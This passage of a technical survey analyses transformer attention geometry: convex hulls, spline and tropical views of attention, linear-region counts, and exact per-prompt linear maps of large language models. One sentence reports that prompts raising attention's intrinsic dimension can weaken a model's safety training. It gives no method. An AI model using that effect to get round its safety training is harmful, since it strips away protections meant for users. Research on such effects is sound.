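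The theorem establishes that outputs stay inside the Minkowski sum, but not that they fill it. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that outputs do fill it, apart from its boundary, if every head can produce any set of positive weights. With $m$ tokens, this requires each head's query vector to have at least $m - 1$ dimensions. Query vectors in GPT-2 small have 64, so the proof does not cover its heads beyond 65 tokens. The proof also relies on setting each head's weights separately, although all the heads compute their queries from the same token.

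The sum also does not determine the heads. The hexagon above is also the Minkowski sum of three line segments and a triangle half the size of head 1's, so one cannot tell from its shape alone whether it came from two heads or four. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. For example, a rectangle splits into segments in infinitely many ways.

Fel and colleagues use the theorem to motivate their hypothesis that the activations of DINOv2, a vision transformer, are sums of mixtures of a few landmark points, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. Concepts would then be bounded convex regions instead of directions. Attention makes this hypothesis natural but does not imply it, because the corners of an attention hull are the tokens of a single image, while the hypothesis needs landmarks that many images share. Normalisation between layers also breaks the argument,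 since it is not affine. Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and note that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

### Counting dimensions

Balestriero and colleagues also bound the dimension of the Minkowski sum. Points with nonzero weight are the only ones that contribute to a head's output, so the dimension for token $i$ is at most

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \#\{\, j \le i : \alpha^h_{ij} > 0 \,\}.$$

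Subtracting 1 for each head would tighten the bound, since two points span at most a line and three at most a plane. In the hexagon example, this lowers the bound from 6 to 4, but the true dimension is 2 because everything lies in a plane.

The bound is weak because softmax weights are never zero. Every available token counts in every head, so the sum is always $H \times i$, which depends on the token's position and nothing else about the text. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads and vectors of length 4,096, so from the 128th token onwards the bound no longer rules out any part of the space.

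To get a number that varies with the text, Balestriero and colleagues count only the weights above a tenth of the largest weight in the head. They chose this threshold because the distribution of weights they measured has a bend there. They call this count the intrinsic dimension of attention. It measures how widely attention spreads, but the theorem no longer applies to it.

If the tokens below the threshold have total weight $\delta$, dropping them and rescaling the other weights moves the head's output by at most $\delta$ times the largest distance between two of the head's points. The output is therefore close to the hull of the counted tokens when $\delta$ is small. But $\delta$ can be large if many tokens fall below the threshold. For example, if one token has weight 0.05 and 200 others have weight 0.00475 each, all 200 fall just below the threshold of 0.005. The count is then 1, although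 the uncounted tokens have 95% of the weight.

The count also ignores where the points are. Ten tokens with identical projected vectors add ten to it and nothing to the dimension.

### More dimensions allow more regions

The attention output passes to the feed-forward layer, whose neurons divide the input space into regions. Balestriero and colleagues state that the number of these regions the output can reach grows exponentially with attention's intrinsic dimension. For a fixed residual vector $x_i$, the possible values of $x_i + a_i$ lie in a flat slice of some dimension $D$. A Llama layer's gate boundaries are flat, so the earlier formula for the maximum number of regions applies to the slice, with $D$ in place of the number of inputs. For 500 neurons, this gives at most 501 regions in one dimension, 125,251 in two and about 20.8 million in three. "Exponentially" is a loose description,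 since the growth factor shrinks with each added dimension and the count cannot exceed $2^{500}$.

The formula gives an upper bound, as Balestriero and colleagues note. It counts the regions in the whole infinite slice, but the attention output is confined to a bounded part of it. Balestriero and colleagues add that having many regions is necessary but not sufficient for the abilities they hope to explain, such as learning from examples in the prompt.

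When fed directly into the original three-neuron network, head 1's triangle alone reaches two of the seven regions, while the hexagon reaches all seven. If the hexagon is shrunk to a tenth of its size around $(0.3, 0.3)$, it reaches only one. The dimension is 2 in all three cases, so the second head opened up more regions here by making the set larger, not by adding a dimension.

Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained one-layer transformers to reproduce a sine curve. Longer contexts and more heads both gave more regions and a closer fit. They then gave Llama 3 models arithmetic questions preceded by up to ten worked examples. When the examples raised the thresholded count in the last layer, the models answered more questions correctly. Putting random tokens before the question also raised the count, but in the first layer, and did not reliably improve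 their answers.

The random tokens are a useful control because they rule out length alone as the explanation, but the result is still a correlation. A relevant example both draws attention from later tokens and improves the answer, so the number of regions and the quality of the answer would rise together even if the first had no effect on the second. It is also not entirely clear how tokens were counted. Cosentino and Shekkizhar give the threshold only as 0.1. If this is an absolute weight, the count for each head could not exceed nine, and it would be zero when attention is spread evenly over ten or more tokens. Yet they report that attention in the first layer is close to even and that its count rises with every kind of added text, which fits a threshold relative to the largest weight.

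Balestriero and colleagues also report that prompts which raise the intrinsic dimension can weaken the effect of a model's safety training.

### With ReLU, attention is piecewise cubic

The theorem of Lai and colleagues is about the function itself. They replace the softmax with a ReLU applied to each score separately, so that a head outputs

$$\sum_{j} \max(0,\, s_{ij})\, V u_j, \qquad s_{ij} = (Q u_i)\cdot(K u_j).$$

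The query and the key are each linear in the tokens, so the score is quadratic. The ReLU either keeps the score or replaces it with zero. Multiplying by the value vector, which is also linear in the tokens, raises the degree to three.

The pieces meet where a score is zero. Since the score is a quadratic polynomial in the entries of the two tokens, each boundary is a quadric surface, the higher-dimensional relative of an ellipse or hyperbola. For an example, let the tokens be single numbers $s$ and $t$. Lai and colleagues allow biases, so the second token can have the query $(t, 1)$ and a token with value $v$ the key $(v, -1)$. The second token's scores are then $st - 1$ and $t^2 - 1$, and its output is

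$$s\,\max(0,\, st - 1) + t\,\max(0,\, t^2 - 1).$$

The first boundary is the hyperbola $st = 1$, and the second is the pair of lines $t = \pm 1$. At $(2,2)$ both scores are 3 and the output is 12. The region between the hyperbola's branches is not convex, so even this tiny model has no polytopes.

A cubic spline in computer graphics joins its pieces smoothly, but the definition in *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* requires only that the pieces' values match where they meet. The slope of ReLU attention does jump at a boundary.

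ReLU attention is simpler if only one token moves. Scores are linear in the query, so when $u_i$ moves and the earlier tokens stay fixed, each earlier token contributes a piecewise-linear term with a flat boundary. Only the token's score with itself produces a cubic term. Interpretability experiments often change a single token's vector, and for them ReLU attention is closer to an ordinary ReLU layer than one would expect from the word "cubic".

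Stacking layers multiplies the degrees. Substituting a cubic into a cubic gives degree nine, and a ReLU feed-forward layer in between doesn't change the degree. After $t$ layers the degree is at most $3^t$, which is 531,441 for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small and about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ for the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B. The boundaries also become more complicated, because a score in the second layer multiplies two cubics and its boundary can therefore have degree six. With gated feed-forward layers, each block could multiply the degree by six instead of three.

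### Is every spline a transformer?

Lai and colleagues also proved a partial converse. ReLU attention can multiply two entries $x$ and $y$, because

$$xy = x\max(0, y) - x\max(0, -y),$$

and one head can compute each term on the right. Other heads copy entries from one token to another. Repeating the construction about $\log_2 k$ times produces every product of up to $k$ entries. A final ReLU network then takes maxima and minima of combinations of these products. So a ReLU transformer without normalisation can represent any function of the form

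$$f = \max_i \min_j f_{ij}$$

with finitely many polynomials $f_{ij}$.

If the Pierce–Birkhoff conjecture, which dates from 1956, is true, that covers every continuous piecewise-polynomial function with polynomial boundaries. Lai and colleagues therefore assumed the conjecture when they stated the full converse, that every such spline is a transformer.

*Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is true for splines* (Lai and Lim, 2025) proves the conjecture for pieces with flat boundaries. For pieces of degree $d$, polynomials of degree at most $2d + 1$ are enough. The paper's bound on the number of polynomials needed grows like $b^{2n^2} d^n$ for $b$ hyperplanes in $n$ variables, and at $n = 768$ the exponent of $b$ is over a million. The proof shows that a suitable transformer exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could build or train it.

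The conjecture is false when the boundaries are curved. Lai, Lim and Ren (2026), in *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false*, give a counterexample in 30 variables, which they found with a system of GPT and Claude models and checked in the proof language Lean. The input is a pair of symmetric $5 \times 5$ matrices $X$ and $Y$. The function equals the smallest of 40 quadratic expressions when both that value and the determinant of $X$ are positive, and zero otherwise. It is continuous because $X$ is invertible wherever all 40 expressions are positive, so the determinant cannot change sign without the function first falling to zero.

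The function also quadruples when its input doubles. If it had a max–min formula, the signs of finitely many polynomials of degree at most two would therefore determine where it is positive. No such formula exists, because the determinant has degree five, and for any finite list of such polynomials there are two inputs where each polynomial has the same sign at both, but the function is positive at one and zero at the other.

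ReLU transformers without normalisation can therefore represent only piecewise polynomials. They can represent all those with flat boundaries, but only some of those with curved boundaries, such as $s\max(0, st-1)$.

### Softmax does not smooth ReLU

Lai and colleagues warn against concluding from the title of the 2024 paper that ordinary attention is a slightly rounded version of the cubic spline, much as SiLU is a rounded ReLU. Softmax is a smooth version of picking the largest score, whereas the natural smooth version of ReLU is softplus. They recommend softplus for smooth attention that stays close to a spline.

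With two tokens that both score $-1$, ReLU gives each a weight of 0, while softmax gives each a weight of one half. Adding the same constant to every score can change the ReLU weights but does not change the softmax weights. Lowering the softmax temperature makes it approach hard attention, not ReLU attention.

The gap between softmax attention and ReLU attention also has no bound, whereas SiLU and ReLU differ by at most about 0.278. ReLU attention weights need not sum to one, so the output can leave the convex hull of the value vectors. With single-number tokens 0 and $t$ and no biases, ReLU attention outputs $t^3$ at the second token. At $t = 2$ that is 8, while softmax attention gives 1.96 and cannot exceed 2. A second layer without residual connections raises the ReLU output to $t^9$, while the softmax output stays between 0 and $t$.

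The theorems hold with residual connections, but Lai and colleagues also leave out normalisation because it "introduces additional nonlinearity that does not fit in our framework". They do not regard it as critical to how a transformer works. Their view is reasonable for the boundaries in the first layer. As with Llama's gates, dividing by the norm changes no signs if there are no biases, so the quadric surfaces do not move. However, the degree of $3^t$ no longer applies. Normalised vectors have bounded length, so a head's output stays bounded however large the tokens become, rather than growing as that degree implies.

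### Uses of the two results

The convex hull is the safer tool for a trained language model, since it needs no change to the architecture. It can bound how far an edited attention pattern could move a head's output, or how much removing a few lightly weighted tokens would change that output. Because the hull holds for any weights, it cannot explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. The thresholded dimension does depend on the weights, but it only describes how attention spreads over a prompt and does not carry the theorem's guarantee.

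The spline theorem involves the queries and keys, and it determines which functions an idealised transformer can represent. For a model trained with ReLU attention, it also locates the first layer's boundaries exactly. It does not identify regions for a softmax model or estimate how far such a model is from a spline.

Neither result divides the inputs of a softmax transformer into pieces. The Minkowski sum can be used to count pieces only if attention is hard, and *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) uses it in that case.

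## What can be counted when attention picks a single token?

In a transformer with hard attention, two inputs lie in the same attention region if every head gives all its weight to the same token for both. In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu worked out the shape of these regions and how fast their number can grow with text length. Their results hold under conditions that ordinary language models do not meet.

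### Maxima in place of sums

Su and Liu use tropical algebra, also known as max-plus algebra. It replaces the sum of two numbers with the larger of the two, and their product with their ordinary sum. For example, the tropical sum of 2 and 3 is 3, and their tropical product is 5. Many familiar laws still hold, including the distributive law, which becomes $a + \max(b,c) = \max(a+b,\, a+c)$. There is no tropical subtraction, however, because if the larger of two numbers is 3 and one of them is 3, the other could be anything up to 3.

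An ordinary polynomial is a sum of products, and its tropical counterpart is a maximum of affine functions. Each output of a max-affine spline layer computes such a maximum. In the strict definition, the slopes of a tropical polynomial are whole numbers, but Su and Liu allow any real slopes. A ReLU network also subtracts, so each of its outputs is a difference of two maxima of affine functions.

The link to softmax is its denominator, a sum of exponentials. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and a temperature $\tau > 0$, the log-sum-exp function is

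$$\tau \ln \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j/\tau}.$$

For the scores 1 and 2, the log-sum-exp $\tau \ln \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$ equals 2.31 at temperature $\tau = 1$, 2.06 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 2.000005 at $\tau = 0.1$. With $N$ scores, it exceeds the largest by at most $\tau \ln N$, so it approaches the largest score as $\tau$ falls to zero. Its derivatives with respect to the scores are the softmax weights, which tend to 1 for the highest-scoring token and 0 for all others. Standard attention, with its scores already divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, has $\tau = 1$. Lowering the temperature from 1 to $\tau$ has the same effect on the weights as multiplying every score by $1/\tau$.

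### The keys divide up the queries

Hold a head's key vectors $k_j$, one for each token, fixed and let its query vector $q$ vary. Token $j$ wins if $q \cdot k_j$ is the largest score. As in vector quantisation, this amounts to comparing distances, because

$$\|q - k_j\|^2 - \|k_j\|^2 = \|q\|^2 - 2\, q\cdot k_j.$$

Hard attention picks the token whose key has the smallest squared distance from the query minus the key's squared length. A power diagram uses the same kind of rule. It gives each site a weight and assigns a point to the site with the smallest squared distance minus weight. Hard attention with fixed keys therefore divides query space into a power diagram, with the keys as sites and their squared lengths as weights. If all keys have the same length, the weights cancel and attention picks the nearest key, as in an ordinary Voronoi diagram.

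The boundary between tokens $j$ and $l$ is the hyperplane $q\cdot(k_j - k_l) = 0$, which passes through the origin. Every cell is therefore a cone, so scaling up a query vector never changes which token it selects.

Take four keys in the plane and a query $(x, y)$:

| Key | Weight | Score | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A = (1, 0)$ | 1 | $x$ | wedge of 108° |
| $B = (0, 1)$ | 1 | $y$ | wedge of 108° |
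| $C = (-1, -1)$ | 2 | $-x-y$ | wedge of 143° |
| $D = (0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | empty |

Key $D$ never wins, because the other three scores add up to zero and so at least one is positive unless the query is zero. The query $(0.1, 0.2)$ is closer to $D$ than to any other key, yet $B$ wins with a score of 0.2. In a Voronoi diagram of the same keys, $D$'s cell would be the triangle with corners $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac32)$ and $(-\tfrac32, \tfrac12)$.

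Because $D$ is the average of $A$, $B$ and $C$, its score is always the average of theirs and cannot exceed the largest. In general, the keys that have a cell are exactly the corners of the convex hull of all the keys. Su and Liu attribute the empty cells in one of their illustrations to small weights, but a small weight alone does not make a cell empty. If $D$ moves to $(0.6, 0.6)$, it is still the shortest key, but it lies outside the triangle and has the highest score in a wedge of about 23°.

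In many dimensions, most keys are corners of the keys' convex hull. Suppose 1,000 keys have 64 entries each, drawn from a standard normal distribution. A query of length 1 pointing along one of these keys scores about 8 with that key and seldom much above 3 with any other, so that key wins. A key near the average of the others would still never win.

Comparing every pair of scores would overcount the regions. The four keys form six pairs, and the lines where two scores are equal cut the plane into 12 wedges. Only three of the tokens ever have the highest score, so there are only three regions. The extra boundaries mark changes in the order of the lower-scoring tokens, and Su and Liu call the nine surplus pieces "ghost regions".

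Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the most heavily weighted token is the same at every temperature. For fixed keys, the power diagram therefore shows which token an ordinary softmax head attends to most, but not by how much. At the query $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $\tau = 1$, $B$ has 30% of the weight, and $D$ has 25% even though no query gives it the most weight.

### Several heads together

Each head has its own query matrix, so Su and Liu compare heads by writing every score in terms of the token's own vector $x$. Head $h$ gives token $j$ the score $x\cdot a^h_j$, where $a^h_j$ combines the key with the head's query matrix. Each head then divides the same $d$-dimensional space into cones, and the layer's regions are the overlaps of these cones.

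There are $N^H$ ways for $H$ heads to choose among $N$ tokens, but geometry can rule some of them out. If one head uses the keys $A$, $B$ and $C$ and another uses their negatives, each head has three boundary rays, and the six rays divide the plane into six wedges. Only six of the nine possible pairs of tokens therefore occur. In the three missing pairs, the heads would pick a key and its own negative, whose scores cannot both be positive.

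The layer's regions correspond to the corners of the Minkowski sum of the heads' key hulls, by the same construction used earlier for attention outputs. Su and Liu use this to show that one layer has at most $N^H$ regions when $H < d$. When $H \ge d$, the number grows no faster than $(HN)^{d-1}$. The exponent is $d-1$ instead of $d$ because the regions are cones, so a sphere around the origin, which has dimension $d-1$, meets all of them.

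### How fast the count grows with the text

For a stack of $L$ blocks, the largest possible number of regions grows with the number of tokens $N$ as

$$N^{HL} \ \text{ if } H < d, \qquad N^{(d-1)L} \ \text{ if } H \ge d,$$

up to constant factors. Here $d \ge 2$, $H$, $L$ and the width of the feed-forward layers stay fixed while $N$ grows. Su and Liu prove an upper bound and a matching lower bound. GPT-2 small has 12 heads, 12 blocks and vectors of length 768, so the exponent for a model of its shape is 144. Doubling the text could then multiply the maximum by about $2^{144}$, or $2\times10^{43}$.

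The upper bound comes from counting pieces one block at a time. Each head selects the same token throughout an attention region, so if the value vectors are fixed, attention adds a constant vector to $x$ there. By the usual formula for a ReLU layer, the $d_{\mathrm{ff}}$ neurons that follow cut each attention region into at most $B = \sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{d_{\mathrm{ff}}}{j}$ pieces. For example, two attention regions in the plane and two ReLU neurons give at most $2 \times 4 = 8$ pieces. If attention has at most $V$ regions, a block has at most $VB$ pieces. The block is affine on each piece, so the next block can cut each piece into at most $VB$ pieces, and $L$ blocks give at most $(VB)^L$. The proof assumes that no boundary of a later block coincides with a whole region of the earlier ones.

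The constant $B$ does not depend on $N$, so the growth rate leaves it out. For layers of GPT-2 small's size, however, $B$ exceeds $10^{700}$, while $N^H$ is only about $10^{36}$ at the model's full context of 1,024 tokens. The formula describes how the maximum changes with text length, but in a model of realistic width the feed-forward layers contribute far more to the size of that maximum.

The lower bound comes from a network that folds the input onto itself. Each active head controls one coordinate $s$ of the vector and also reads a shared coordinate $t$, which stays close to ½. Token $j$ has the key $(p_j, -\tfrac12 p_j^2)$ with $p_j = (j - \tfrac12)/N$. Its score with the query $(s, t)$ is

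$$s\,p_j - \tfrac12 t\,p_j^2 = \frac t2\left[\Big(\frac st\Big)^2 - \Big(\frac st - p_j\Big)^2\right],$$

so the head selects the token whose $p_j$ is closest to $s/t$. These keys lie on a parabola, where every point is a corner of the hull, and no token is wasted.

With two tokens, $p_1 = \tfrac14$ and $p_2 = \tfrac34$. Attention picks token 1 on the interval $(\tfrac{3}{32}, \tfrac{5}{32})$ and token 2 on $(\tfrac{11}{32}, \tfrac{13}{32})$. The values add $\tfrac38$ to the first interval and $\tfrac18$ to the second, which moves both onto $(\tfrac{15}{32}, \tfrac{17}{32})$. The feed-forward layer then stretches this interval by a factor of 16 around its centre, so that it fills $(0, 1)$. Each starting interval now covers the whole range, so the next block can repeat this inside each of them, producing four intervals after two blocks and $2^L$ after $L$ blocks.

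With $N$ tokens, each active coordinate contributes $N^L$ intervals. Using $\min(H, d-1)$ heads on separate coordinates gives the exponents above. The construction needs queries with at least two dimensions and two feed-forward neurons for each active head.

The folding network is possible in exact arithmetic but would not work on a computer with ordinary precision. With 1,000 tokens, each block stretches its intervals 8,000-fold, so the intervals that remain after 12 blocks are about $10^{-47}$ wide.

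All of its constructed regions also share one matrix. The feed-forward layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, so the stretch is linear, and attention adds only constants. The regions therefore differ only in their offsets, and the output jumps at the boundaries between them. Su and Liu define linear regions for continuous maps, and this network is discontinuous, but one can still count the connected pieces on which it is affine.

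Black and colleagues thought regions mattered for interpretability because a direction could have a different effect in each. The regions constructed here all have the same matrix, so a direction has the same effect in every one, however many there are. Ma and Wolfinger also object that counting regions does not by itself make a model interpretable. They prefer to associate each region with a concept and follow concepts from region to region.

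### How close does softmax come?

Suppose token $i$ beats every other token by a score margin of at least $\delta$. Softmax then gives each of the others at most $e^{-\delta/\tau}$ times the winner's weight. All the losers together therefore have at most $(N-1)e^{-\delta/\tau}$, and the attention output $A(q)$ satisfies

$$\|A(q) - v_i\| \le D_i\,(N-1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau},$$

where $v_i$ is the winner's value vector and $D_i$ is its largest distance from any other value vector. Su and Liu also bound the derivatives. If $K_i$ is the largest distance from the winning key to any other, the Jacobian of the attention output with respect to the query has norm at most

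$$\frac{2D_iK_i}{\tau}\,(N-1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau}.$$

For 1,000 tokens, the factor $(N-1)e^{-\delta/\tau}$ is 0.045 when the margin is 10 times the temperature and 0.006 when it is 12 times. When the margin is 5 times the temperature, the factor is 6.7 and the bound is useless, because a weighted average can never be further than $D_i$ from $v_i$. An intermediate step in the proof has a sharper factor that stays below 1, but it is still 0.87 at that margin. Longer texts need larger margins. With 100,000 tokens, the margin must be about 14.6 times the temperature to bring the original factor down to 0.045.

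The bound covers the worst case, in which all the losing tokens tie for second place. In the example with four keys, the query $(3, 1)$ has a margin of 2. At $\tau = 1$ the factor is 0.41, but the losing tokens hold only 16% of the weight. Doubling the query's length doubles the margin and reduces the factor to 0.055. A trained model cannot lengthen its queries without limit, because normalisation fixes the length of the vectors it computes them from.

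Near a boundary, the margin shrinks to zero and hard attention approximates softmax attention poorly at any temperature. When two tokens are exactly tied, softmax returns the midpoint of their values, while hard attention jumps from one value to the other.

The folding network depends on small margins. At the centre of an interval, the winning token's score exceeds its neighbours' by only $1/(4N^2)$, which is $2.5\times10^{-7}$ for 1,000 tokens. Reaching a margin-to-temperature ratio of 10 at $\tau = 1$ would require multiplying the scores by 40 million. The error bounds cover only a single attention layer, and each later block of this network would magnify any remaining error 8,000 times. So although softmax comes close to hard attention when the margin is large, the maximum region count does not carry over to a softmax model with ordinary scores.

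### One vector moves while the context stays fixed

The region counts describe how the output changes as one token's vector varies, with the context's keys and values held fixed in every block. This assumption nearly holds for the last token of a text in a language model, since changing that token doesn't change the earlier ones. It isn't exact because the last token also attends to itself, and its own key changes with it.

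Let the query and key matrices be the identity, and let an earlier token have the key $(1, 0)$. If the last token is $(x, y)$, the earlier token's score is $x$ and the last token's score is $x^2 + y^2$. Attention therefore selects the last token outside the circle of radius ½ centered at $(\tfrac12, 0)$ and the earlier token inside it. The region outside the circle is not convex, and the output varies within it because the last token's value changes with $(x, y)$.

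If all the tokens vary, every score is a product of two changing vectors. Su and Liu note that the boundaries are then generally quadratic, as they are for the ReLU attention of Lai and colleagues. The power diagram is a slice through this larger space with the keys held fixed.

Su and Liu also leave out LayerNorm and RMSNorm. As with Llama's gates, RMSNorm would keep the first layer's boundaries flat but make the map inside each region non-affine, so the count across several blocks fails. They point out that their argument still works with the norms held at fixed values. The argument also requires ReLU feed-forward layers, which excludes SwiGLU.

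### When the values are the scores

Hard attention jumps because the winner's value generally has nothing to do with the score that made it win. If each token's value is its own score, a head outputs

$$\sum_j \alpha_j s_j = \max_j s_j,$$

which is continuous, since tied tokens have the same value. Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, use this to imitate maxout networks, which are stacks of max-affine spline layers with $p$ pieces for each output.

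Gu and colleagues prove that three hard-attention blocks can reproduce any maxout layer exactly on a bounded set of inputs, as long as $p$ is no larger than the number of tokens. $3D$ blocks are therefore enough for a network with $D$ such layers. The feed-forward layer applies the same function to every token, so the construction first shifts the tokens into separate parts of space, where that function can treat each of them differently. Attention then adds up the tokens' contributions to each affine function, and a further attention layer takes the maximum. Gu and colleagues use ReLU feed-forward layers and no normalisation, but unlike Su and Liu, they let every token vary.

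Softmax approximates this construction even at ties. If two scores differ by $g$ and we multiply them by $\lambda$ before the softmax, the output falls short of the maximum by $g/(1+e^{\lambda g})$. This is again the gap between swish and ReLU, and it is at most $0.278/\lambda$. For the full network, Gu and colleagues also obtain an error proportional to $1/\lambda$. No margin between the scores is needed because it hardly matters which score the head returns when they are nearly tied.

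They then show that the number of linear regions grows at least exponentially with depth. For two tokens of one number each, their formula gives at least 81 regions for a network with 12 blocks, six heads and vectors of length 13. They count a function's regions as an architecture's if the architecture can approximate that function arbitrarily closely. A softmax transformer has no linear regions of its own, so the count describes the piecewise-linear functions it can approximate.

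A transformer could need to be very deep to imitate an arbitrary piecewise-linear function. The general construction uses about $3R^{2nT+1}/(T-1)$ blocks for a function with $R$ regions on $T$ tokens of $n$ numbers each. With ten regions and two tokens of one number each, the exact formula gives 299,997 blocks. Gu and colleagues conclude that attention computes the maximum and the feed-forward layers compute affine maps. However, they show only that a transformer can divide the work this way, and trained models may not.

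### Does hard attention search for the best path?

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) make the stronger claim that attention becomes a tropical matrix product in the zero-temperature limit, with output $\max_j(s_{ij} + v_j)$ for token $i$. Stacked layers would then perform the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the best path through a network by extending paths one step at a time. Alpay and Senturk offer this as an explanation of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps.

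The theorem is incorrect for ordinary attention. With scores $(1, 0)$ and values $(0, 5)$, hard attention selects the first token and returns 0, but the theorem's formula gives 5. The proof correctly finds that the output tends to the selected token's value. It then rewrites that value as the tropical product minus the largest score, which in this example is 4 instead of 0. Finally, it drops the subtraction, which gives 5.

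Su and Liu describe the change needed to get a tropical formula. If the values grow as $e^{u_j/\tau}$ when the temperature $\tau$ falls, then $\tau$ times the logarithm of the output tends to $\max_j(s_j + u_j) - \max_j s_j$. The values in a standard transformer do not depend on the temperature, so this formula does not apply to them.

The claim about paths fails along with the theorem. In an example from Alpay and Senturk, token 3 gives scores of 5 to token 0, 4 to token 1 and 1 to token 2. The best path runs from token 0 through token 1 and has a total score of 8. Hard attention at token 3 picks token 0, which has the highest score, without comparing path totals. Alpay and Senturk acknowledge that real transformers run at a finite temperature, and they leave open how close trained models come to the limit.

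One can instead build the tropical product into the architecture. Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, take logarithms of the inputs, compute queries, keys and values by max-plus multiplication, and score each pair by how close query and key are:

$$S_{ij} = -\Big[\max_c (q_{ic} - k_{jc}) - \min_c (q_{ic} - k_{jc})\Big].$$

Here $c$ runs over the entries of the vectors. Adding the same number to every entry of a query or key leaves the score unchanged. The head computes $\max_j(S_{ij} + v_j)$ for each entry of the values, then exponentiates the result to return to ordinary numbers. So the head is piecewise linear in the logarithms of its inputs, but not in the inputs themselves. Hashemi and colleagues prove that $T$ layers can carry out $T$ steps of a best-path calculation on a graph, with one head per vertex.

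Tropical attention beat both softmax and an adaptive version of softmax in 29 of 33 comparisons. The comparisons used small transformers trained on eleven algorithmic tasks and tested on longer inputs, larger numbers and deliberately perturbed inputs. When the task was to find the $k$-th smallest number in a list longer than those used in training, tropical attention's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 68%, against 3% for softmax and 17% for the adaptive version.

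The method did less well on the shortest-path task, which is closest to the theorem. Mean squared error on longer inputs fell from 37.6 with softmax to 20.1, but on larger numbers it was 59.4, slightly worse than the adaptive version's 58.2. Evidently, a model that can represent an algorithm will not necessarily learn it in training. Hashemi and colleagues also note that the method may be slower and that they have not shown it works for language or images.

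### Routers that really do choose

Some language models already use hard selection outside attention. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to the $k$ experts with the highest scores. The other experts do not process that token, so the router's boundaries are sharp even without a zero-temperature limit.

Su, Gong and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* that a router with $k = 1$ divides its input space into a power diagram. The router scores expert $i$ as $w_i\cdot x + b_i$, so that expert has the site $w_i$ and the weight $\|w_i\|^2 + 2b_i$. With nonzero biases, the boundaries need not pass through the origin.

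For larger $k$, each set of $k$ experts has its own convex region, but the inputs that reach a given expert can form a non-convex set. For example, if three experts have the keys $A$, $B$ and $C$ as their router weights and the router selects two at a time, expert $A$ is active wherever its score is not the lowest. This region is a non-convex wedge of 252°.

If there are $E$ experts with $m$ ReLU neurons each, Su and colleagues bound the number of linear regions by

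$$\binom{E}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{km}{j}.$$

The first factor counts the possible sets of experts, and the second counts the regions that the $km$ active neurons can make within one set. With 8 of 64 experts active, there are about 4.4 billion possible sets, although each token uses only an eighth of the neurons. The bound assumes boundaries in general position and experts wide enough that the router's boundaries add little to the count.

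To show that the count can grow at this rate, Su and colleagues rely on a lemma that some router can select every possible set of $k$ experts. The lemma requires enough input dimensions. With only one, the scores of ten experts cross at most 45 times, so they appear in at most 46 different orders, which is too few to select all 252 sets of five. It is enough to have at least as many input dimensions as experts, and language models usually have many more.

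When $k$ is 2 or more, the layer's output is not affine within a so-called linear region, even if every expert uses ReLU, because the layer averages the selected experts' outputs with softmax weights that depend on the input. Su and colleagues ignore these weights and count only the boundaries. With $k = 1$, the selected expert always has weight 1 in their formula, so a layer of ReLU experts is exactly affine in each region.

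## Can a transformer be written as a linear map at one input?

For any single prompt, one can find matrices that map the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first block) to the transformer's exact output. Once the prompt is fixed, the gates, attention weights and normalisation scales are fixed numbers. Holding them at those values leaves only linear steps, which multiply together to give a frozen map. In a ReLU network, the corresponding matrix applies throughout a linear region. A transformer has no linear regions, so its frozen map is only guaranteed to be exact for that prompt.

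### Freezing each operation

An asterisk below marks a number computed at the chosen prompt and then held constant.

In RMSNorm, replacing the scale $r(x)$ with the number $r^*$ turns the layer into multiplication by the fixed matrix $\Gamma/r^*$, where $\Gamma$ holds the gains. In attention, the softmax weights become constants $\alpha^{h*}_{ij}$, so each head's output is linear in the vectors it averages.

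In SwiGLU, either of the two factors, $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g u)$ or $W_p u$, can be frozen. The usual choice is to freeze the first by putting its values $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g u^*)$ on the diagonal of a matrix $S^*$, which turns the layer into $W_2 S^* W_p u$. In a plain GELU or SiLU layer, freezing the gate gives the averaged matrix $MGW$ of the soft region assignment.

A whole block without biases then reads

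$$x'_i = x_i + \sum_{j\le i}\Big(\sum_h \alpha^{h*}_{ij}\, O_h V_h\Big)\frac{\Gamma}{r^*_j}\,x_j, \qquad x''_i = \Big(I + W_2 S^*_i W_p \frac{\Gamma'}{r'^*_i}\Big)x'_i,$$

where the primes on $\Gamma$ and $r$ mark the second normalisation. Stacking blocks multiplies such matrices, and collecting the terms for each input token gives

$$y^* = \sum_i J^+_i\, x^*_i,$$

with one matrix $J^+_i$ per token. Biases would add an offset, as they do in a ReLU region.

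Automatic differentiation software can compute the products of these matrices. Its "detach" command treats a quantity as a constant during differentiation. Detaching the scales, attention weights and gates leaves the model's output unchanged, and differentiating the detached model yields the matrices $J^+_i$.

### Golden's reconstructions

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) applied this procedure to Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The output $y$ is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. In double precision, the frozen map reproduced $y$ with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. For a prompt of eight tokens, computing the full set of matrices took 10 to 20 seconds on one GPU.

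The first version of Golden's paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), includes a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and reports errors of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit. The error shrinks with the rounding error of the arithmetic, as expected for an algebraic identity. The later version drops "locally linear" from the title and more accurately calls the models "pointwise" linear.

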